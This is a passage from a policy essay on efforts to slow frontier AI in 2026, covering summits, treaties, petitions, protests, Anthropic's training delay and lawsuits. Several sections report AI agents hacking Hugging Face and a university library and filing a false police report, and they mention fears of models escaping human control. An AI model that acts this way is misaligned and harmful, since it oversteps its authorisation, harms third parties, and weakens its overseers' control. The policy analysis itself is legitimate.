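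This matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because a company could spend months using an unreleased model to build its successor. If the exemption covers that, the strictest AI law now in force barely regulates the research that protesters outside Anthropic most want to stop. SB 53, which is weaker in most ways, at least requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. European officials know about the issue. The panel of scientists held a special meeting on escapes and recursive self-improvement on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

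Enforcement has also opened lawful channels that did not exist when Stop AI began its blockades. Employees of AI developers can report violations to the AI Office through a secure tool, and companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel. Members of the public can also file complaints, but only about AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot sold by the company that made the underlying model. These channels are more useful to an insider at a frontier lab than to a protester. They are only a few months old, so hardly anybody can have exhausted them.

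### Four summits

The EU could pass a law because its members had already agreed to be bound by majority votes. Nothing similar exists globally, so governments have mostly made promises about AI at summits.

| Summit | Who signed | A checkable promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Support a shared scientific report on AI risks | Kept, with full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
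| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies, later 20 | Each company publishes a safety framework by February 2025 | Partly kept, by 12 of the 20 as of March 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the US or UK | Set up an observatory on AI's energy use | Kept, in April 2025 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Companies publish findings about how people use AI | Some were already doing so in 2025 |

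The British government hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Both the United States and China signed it, but it committed them to very little. Yoshua Bengio led the international scientific report on AI safety, which gave governments a common account of the evidence.

A smaller group at Bletchley, which did not include China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This testing was slow to develop and depended on the companies' consent. In November 2024, the British and American safety institutes published a joint evaluation of a Claude model, which Anthropic had voluntarily let them test before release.

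The Seoul summit produced the most useful pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed. The companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. Governments also signed two less important declarations, one by leaders of ten countries and the EU and the other by ministers from a larger group.

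On paper this is a conditional pause, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to it. It is weaker in practice because each company sets its own level and judges whether it has reached that level.

Companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with a published policy in March 2025, including xAI, which had only a draft. Several of the companies that had not published one were smaller developers, so the companies that mattered most largely kept this promise. It is harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks after publishing them. When PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, there was nobody to rule on whether it had.

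The summits produced nothing binding, but lawmakers soon made parts of the pledge compulsory. SB 53 made the safety framework a legal duty sixteen months after the Seoul summit, and the EU's Code also calls for one. The voluntary promises made these laws easier to pass, since a company that has volunteered to publish a safety plan can't easily argue that publishing one would ruin it.

The later summits moved away from safety, and their name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Paris statement was mostly about access, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global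 governance and did not deal enough with national security.

Campaigners lost almost nothing when both countries refused to sign the statement, because it would have constrained nobody. Vance's speech was the more serious setback. In it, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, announced that it no longer shared the concern it had endorsed at Bletchley.

The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which drew far more signatures than Bletchley's. It was easy to endorse because its measures are voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". Companies made new pledges to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which are worthwhile but have little to do with preventing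 catastrophe. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

### The United Nations, the United States and China

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

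Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are further along. The Science Diplomat reported that after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to write a text and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

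The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day, but it takes effect only after five ratifications. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, largely exempts national security, and sets no limit on how powerful a model may be. So governments can write binding AI treaties fairly quickly when they don't have to give up a strategic advantage.

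A limit on frontier development would depend mainly on the United States and China. Officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, but it is the clearest restriction on AI that both governments have publicly accepted. No public agreement between the two countries appears to limit the training of AI models.

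China has recently said more about the dangers of AI. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is roughly what the protesters outside Anthropic fear from recursive self-improvement. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

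A leading Chinese party journal has now described the same danger, which makes it harder to assert, as opponents of a pause often do, that China would never agree to one. However, the essay is not government policy, and Chinese companies continue to build frontier models and give them away. China also has diplomatic reasons to sound responsible while the United States rejects global governance, and it proposed its own world AI organisation in July 2025. Trump has objected to guardrails that would leave the United States far behind China, and a limit on both countries is the obvious way to meet that objection. Nobody can find out whether China would accept such a limit until someone makes a serious offer.

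The EU was considering a global AI deal after the American midterms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its influence is limited because most of the computing power it would need to restrict is outside the EU.

### Proposals for a treaty

Campaigners have gone further than governments by drafting a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft in November 2025 in which the United States and China would lead a coalition against superintelligence. The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The EU's extra duties start at 10²⁵, so the draft would ban some models that the EU doesn't presume to be risky.

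Verification would depend on chips, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised processors, a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. This makes AI easier to monitor than biological weapons, for example. The main difficulty is that better methods let people train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so any fixed limit on operations would allow more dangerous models every year. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods, but this is much harder to check, and many scientists would find it intolerable.

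Several open letters have called for a treaty like this, but no government appears to have proposed one for negotiation, so it doesn't seem to have been rejected in a diplomatic forum. Governments may still be unwilling to consider it, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the American government is unwilling.

### Is diplomacy slower than usual?

Three years of summits without a binding limit can look like failure. Whether it is depends on how long such agreements normally take.

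The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a demanding comparison because it is among the most successful environmental treaties. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about the chemicals in June 1974. Governments began formal talks in January 1982. They signed a framework convention without limits in March 1985 and the protocol that set the limits in September 1987. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. Governments signed the limits 13 years after the scientific warning and about five years and eight months after talks began.

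If talks on AI began with the Bletchley summit in November 2023, early December 2026 corresponds to about February 1985 in the ozone negotiations, when governments had agreed on no limits and were a few weeks from signing a convention without any. At the same pace, governments would sign limits on AI in July 2029, and these would take effect in November 2030. The lack of a treaty in 2026 is therefore normal, and people who say diplomacy has failed because it has produced no binding limit in three years expect it to move faster than it did in one of its most successful cases.

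But Bletchley was a conference, not the start of a negotiation, so counting from it may make limits seem closer than they are. The ozone case was also easier because only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Most importantly, the United States pushed for strong limits on those chemicals in the 1980s, but it has opposed international rules on AI since the Paris summit. The diplomatic record since 2024 is poor if judged by its direction rather than its speed.

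The normal pace of diplomacy may also be too slow. Someone who expects dangerous systems in the 2040s can wait until 2030 for a treaty, but people with timelines as short as Kaufmyn's can fairly say that diplomacy at this pace won't help in time. For them, the ozone comparison is a reason for despair. It is much harder to argue that blocking a door in San Francisco would speed up negotiations, since the governments that matter most are in Washington and Beijing, and negotiators would still need to agree on verification.

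Ozone diplomacy accelerated after May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments had adopted a convention without limits two months earlier, and they agreed on limits 28 months after the report. Historians disagree about how much the hole influenced the negotiators, who were told not to rely on it while its cause was uncertain. The hacks of 2026 may be having a smaller effect of the same kind. They led OpenAI to ask for a stronger law in California and gave the EU its first enforcement cases, but governments have not yet responded with talks on limits.

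## What have petitions, lawful demonstrations and appeals to companies achieved?

Campaigners can also appeal to AI companies directly. A company can act faster than a legislature, because its chief executive can postpone a training run without a vote or a treaty. But the company can also ignore the appeal without breaking the law. Since 2023, open letters, rallies and hunger strikes have drawn a lot of attention to AI risk, but it is much harder to find a case in which one of them made a company stop doing something.

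### Five public appeals

| Appeal | Date | Demand | Signatures | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 1,100 within a week, later 31,810 | No pause |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 300 at release | Political attention, no commitments |
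| Call for red lines | September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | About 200 prominent people at launch, later more than 300 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 at first, later 134,015 | No prohibition |
| MisAnthropic Statement | November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | 92 names on its website | Shares began trading the next day |

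The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did not achieve its aim. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key company, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Elon Musk was among the first 1,100 people to sign (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). In July 2023 he announced a new AI company, xAI. The institute conceded in a June 2026 *Statement* that the letter had made headlines around the world but "was not heeded".

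The headlines had some effect, since PauseAI took its name from the letter. Some of the letter's less famous requests have also been partly met, with specialised regulators in Europe and outside audits in Illinois. But many other people wanted these too, so only a little of the credit belongs to the letter.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, and Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* put the total number of signatories at more than 300. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the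 statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

The chief executives could easily sign the one-sentence statement because it committed them to nothing. It has been more useful to their critics, who no longer have to prove that a serious person could believe AI might kill everyone.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is easier to judge because it has a deadline. Launched during the UN General Assembly, it asked governments to agree on clear, enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not done so. The closest they have come is the November decision in Geneva to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples. The United States and China had already accepted another of its examples, keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, in 2024.

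The organisers chose not to endorse any specific red line. This probably helped them recruit OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and several Chinese research institutes, but it left governments without a specific proposal to accept or reject.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* attracted far more people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described its supporters as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The count is uncertain because the statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures and the institute's main website 134,015, both undated. Signing takes only a minute, and even the larger figure is only about 1% of the 12 million people whom Stop AI hopes to mobilise in the United States alone.

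*The MisAnthropic Statement* (November 2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could escape human control while racing to build it first, but contains no request that Anthropic could grant. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories included both accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and people who want it stopped. They could agree that Anthropic had misused its reputation for safety, but probably not on what it should do instead.

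A company that voluntarily grants a request can later withdraw what it granted, and campaigners then have to start again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules about how safe a model must be before work continues, once included promises to pause unilaterally if its precautions fell short. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic dropped those promises in February 2026. The coalition criticizes Anthropic for this, and the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) does too.

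### Rallies and hunger strikes

Lawful protests over AI have mostly been small. *Time* magazine counted about 20 people at a PauseAI protest outside a government department in London in May 2024. In June 2025, about 60 people came to a mock trial that PauseAI held outside Google DeepMind's London office, over the company's alleged failure to keep its safety promises. The protest led to no visible change at the company, but it was part of a campaign in which PauseAI UK got 63 politicians to criticise DeepMind publicly.

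The broadest demonstrations came on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, when activists in 50 American cities and campuses called for a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200. (San Francisco may not have been typical, and some campuses could have drawn many more.)

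Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised the rallies two months after its launch. Signs outside OpenAI included "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so extinction was not the crowd's only concern. Congress has not imposed a freeze. It is too early to say whether the rallies made one more likely, and the Democratic victory that followed has many other explanations.

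Hunger strikers have received more coverage per person than anyone else in the movement. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating on 1 September 2025 and sat outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted the company to stop endangering lives through AI development and use its resources to end the global AI race. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded after two weeks.

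Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting. He had asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to. This request was much smaller than Reichstadter's because it was conditional. DeepMind told The Verge that safety was a top priority and did not make the promise.

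In November 2026 Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic, with eight conditions, any one of which would end it. They range from the easiest for the company to meet, putting the warning "AI might kill everyone" on all its products with an explanation of the danger, to the hardest, halting all its AI work and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty between two countries. Callender would also stop if such a treaty were ratified, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt RSI. The other four conditions, which include his own health and a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, have little to do with persuading anyone (TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026)).

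Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly or added the warning. It had already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so the label would mainly have repeated this to customers in blunter words. If Anthropic won't make such a small concession to a man on hunger strike, it is unlikely to halt its research for him. However, it may have worried that agreeing would encourage more hunger strikes, and Callender has said that he would take the same demand to OpenAI next.

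### Polls on slowing AI

Campaigners often reply that the public agrees with them even if few people attend demonstrations. Polls mostly support this, though the answers depend on the question.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is fair because it mentions a trade-off, but "rules" could mean anything from a privacy notice to a ban, and people who have never worried about extinction also support data security.

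The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn. It found that 64% said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe. The wording also needs careful reading because the institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the result. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

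None of these questions measures how much people care. The best evidence on that is still the midterm exit poll, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their vote, though more said so about the cost of living. That share is large for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but the question didn't separate AI safety from data centres. A legislator could reasonably conclude that supporting AI safety rules is popular and that opposing them will lose some votes, though fewer than high prices would.

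On whether blockades are a last resort, the polls favor the critics' case more than the protesters', because they suggest that campaigners could still turn public support into votes.

### Pressure from employees

Companies need skilled researchers more than they need public approval, so employees ought to have more influence than protesters. Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, researchers should also be able to influence a company by leaving it.

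*Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) reported Jacob Coxon's resignation on 9 September 2026. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that he agreed AI could kill all humans and put his personal estimate above 10% within a decade.

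The effect on attention was large. Television interviewers put the question to Amodei, who played down how far Coxon had been criticising Anthropic in particular. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately, as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, recounts. (So8res is the online name of Nate Soares.)

Within days of the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Coxon may not deserve credit for the essay, since Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because of the sudden speed of AI progress since the summer.

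Employees had also organised well before Coxon left. By late July 2026, 1,134 people at frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In a copy of the signatures, akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

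So many insiders signed that the danger is harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy. But they asked the government to act and asked nothing of their employers, which may be why their employers' leaders could sign. Threatening to stop work would have put on more pressure.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier companies.

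Whether that is good advice depends on what those employees do for the companies. If they mainly make a company look responsible and help it recruit, leaving would deprive it of those benefits. If they find dangerous flaws before release, the company could become more reckless without them, and no one like Robinson would be left with inside knowledge to reveal. A coordinated threat to leave unless the company met a specific condition might avoid some of this problem, because the staff would have to leave only if it refused. No such threat has become public, and neither company appears to have changed a specific policy because of the two resignations.

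### What shareholders can do

Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave campaigners a new lawful channel, because the public can now buy its shares and vote at its meetings. Submitting a shareholder proposal will be slow, because the long-standing federal rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission has been reconsidering, requires an investor to have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. At the offer price of $83, a campaigner who bought 302 shares could submit a proposal in November 2027, and one who bought 25 could do so in November 2029.

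Most such proposals are only advisory, so a majority vote for a pause on RSI would embarrass Anthropic without binding it. Shareholders would also struggle to replace its leaders, because Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the board. The trust is meant to stop investors from putting profit ahead of the company's mission, but it can make it just as hard for investors who want more caution to change the board.

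Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce that balance if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At late November's share price, $2 million would buy about 20,000 shares, which a few wealthy supporters of AI safety could easily afford.

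Campaigners have had this channel for less than three weeks, so it is too early to say that it has failed. But a first advisory vote in 2028 would be late for anyone with timelines as short as Kaufmyn's.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, 11 days after protesters blocked Anthropic's doors, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data.) The delay looks a little like what the protesters wanted. Amodei said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

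Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the company would wait longer if needed. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

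Both claims can be right, because one delay can matter a lot to Anthropic's business and much less to AI safety. Anthropic could lose customers if a rival releases a better model during the six weeks. The delay does much less to postpone dangerous AI, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and other companies haven't stopped. The 2023 pause letter asked every major lab to stop for at least six months, whereas only Anthropic has delayed one stage of one model, for about a quarter of that time.

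A second measure, which may matter more, is Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland's group projects that if the company kept this up as AI research became automated, AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

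Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. The comparison is unfair to Amodei's wider proposal, which also calls for a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. But Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he has refused the protesters' main demand.

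No published account links the six-week delay to protest. The case for a link rests on timing, which is ambiguous. Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the November blockade and the MisAnthropic Statement, because the training was due to start that month. The European Union had also been asking developers since August how they protect their models from theft, one of the problems Anthropic says it is using the time to fix. Nobody has shown that this caused the delay either. Campaigners who credit blockades or petitions are guessing, though Amodei's account doesn't rule out outside pressure, because he has an obvious reason to present the delay as voluntary.

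The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI* newsletter of 2 December 2026. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the idea of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. Still, the rise makes it a little harder for a chief executive to tell campaigners that investors would never accept a delay.

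## Can a lawsuit halt frontier AI development?

A court could halt frontier AI development without a new law or treaty by issuing an order called an injunction. Anthropic can end its voluntary training delay whenever it likes, but a company that disobeys an injunction risks heavy fines. Several plaintiffs asked for such injunctions in the autumn of 2026, and no court appears to have granted any of these requests by early December.

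### What a plaintiff has to prove

To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, not just a belief that something is dangerous. In American federal courts, standing requires an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court can remedy. In a 2013 case about government surveillance, the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending".

People have sued over extinction risk before. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would make a black hole that could destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that Wagner's speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing. AI plaintiffs have better evidence. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, whereas the head of Anthropic puts the chance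 of AI going very badly at about 25%. But a federal judge could accept that figure and still hold that a danger to everyone is a matter for Congress.

California's state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. Organisations worried about AI's risk to humanity therefore cite diverted staff time in their complaints.

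The plaintiff must also show that the defendant is breaking the law. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so plaintiffs have to rely on older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice, and lets plaintiffs base their claims on violations of other laws. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property. Ordinary negligence law is less useful because it mostly compensates people after an injury, which would be impossible after extinction.

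A lawsuit can take years to reach trial, so a plaintiff who wants to halt development within months needs a preliminary injunction. *Explaining preliminary injunction* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as an order that applies while the lawsuit is pending. Federal judges ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, which side would suffer more from the wrong decision, and what the public interest requires. California judges mainly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side in the meantime.

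Extinction would be irreparable, but a court must also find that harm is likely before it grants a preliminary injunction. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar and held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. On the reasonable-alternative reading of last resort, a 5% risk of extinction counts for a great deal because the stakes are so high, but a judge who has to find that harm is likely can't reason that way.

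Judges also consider whether an order would harm the public. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to restrict ChatGPT during a news agency's copyright case. LiveLaw's *Irreparable Injury Would Be Caused To Public At Large* (2026) reports the court's concern about people who use the service. Lawyers for AI companies will surely make the same argument against a claim about catastrophe, although a copyright claim is much less serious.

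Waiting too long can also undermine a claim of urgency. Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page covers a case in which Elon Musk's xAI sought an emergency order against a Minnesota law on AI-generated nude images. The judge refused, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months, which suggested that the harm was "not immediate". (An appeal court later paused the law anyway, without explaining why.)

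A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Judges have some freedom over the amount, but a halt to development could cost several of the world's richest companies billions of dollars, more than any advocacy group could guarantee. State attorneys general don't have to post a bond.

### The suit against five companies

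The broadest case began on 12 November 2026, when Irreplaceable Education Fund filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Three other non-profits, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, joined the suit.

Four nonprofits want a court to forbid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best on the day of filing (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The nonprofits also want a ban on AI systems that autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. This second ban is very close to the ban on recursive self-improvement that protesters demanded when they blocked Anthropic's doors a week later.

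The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and that five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). To establish standing, they claim they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)).

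Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also list things AI agents have done, such as trying to hack a university's digital library and sending the Philadelphia police a false report.

Hetzscholdt, a commentator on technology, thinks the plaintiffs have a persuasive case that AI is dangerous but a much harder case for the injunction they want. I agree, mainly because judges usually fit an injunction to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved. If an AI agent breaks into a library's computers, the obvious order would require the company to stop its agents from breaking into computers. To win a freeze on development, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies can't prevent such incidents while they continue to build more capable models.

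A freeze would also be hard to supervise. Someone would have to decide whether a new model that is better at chemistry and worse at law is "more capable" than the old one. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when applying it would make them act as regulators, and the companies will probably ask the court to decline here. They may also argue that the legislature chose to require developers to report on frontier models, not to stop building them. That argument is weaker because California's Supreme Court has distinguished between permitting something and failing to ban it.

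Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately reply. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so their lack of a response in court means little.

Bot Mutiny also cites a CBS report of a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors can break competition law by restricting output together. If the case succeeds, it will be riskier for companies to grant the July marchers' request that every lab commit to a pause if the others do. A court-ordered freeze would largely avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying a judge instead of making a deal with each other.

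### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in rural Highlands County on 1 June 2026, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction.

According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Uthmeier has filed a motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. The limit on new models is milder than a freeze, since OpenAI could continue once a third party had approved its safeguards. It resembles licensing, except that a judge and an outside expert would do the regulator's job.

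Florida's lawyers also used Altman's public support for a slowdown against OpenAI, writing that the company had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". But a chief executive can consistently want a law that slows every company and oppose an order that slows only one.

The motion has two weaknesses. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says Florida's original suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. A judge may not see why that justifies controlling how the company trains its next model. Florida also waited almost four months after suing before asking for urgent help, longer than xAI waited in Minnesota. Uthmeier can reply that the Hugging Face hack, which the motion cites, only came to light in July.

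The motion was still pending in mid-November, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. But according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. Anthropic also stopped some training in the autumn.

The pause may be the most valuable result of any AI lawsuit so far, though nobody has shown that the motion caused it. OpenAI was also answering regulators' questions about the hack. It had a legal reason to pause too, since a judge has less need to order a company to stop if it has already stopped. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, which is what Florida wants to change.

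### Two suits over the Hugging Face breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when its agents hacked Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff but was taking no action. LASST therefore brought its claim under the Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

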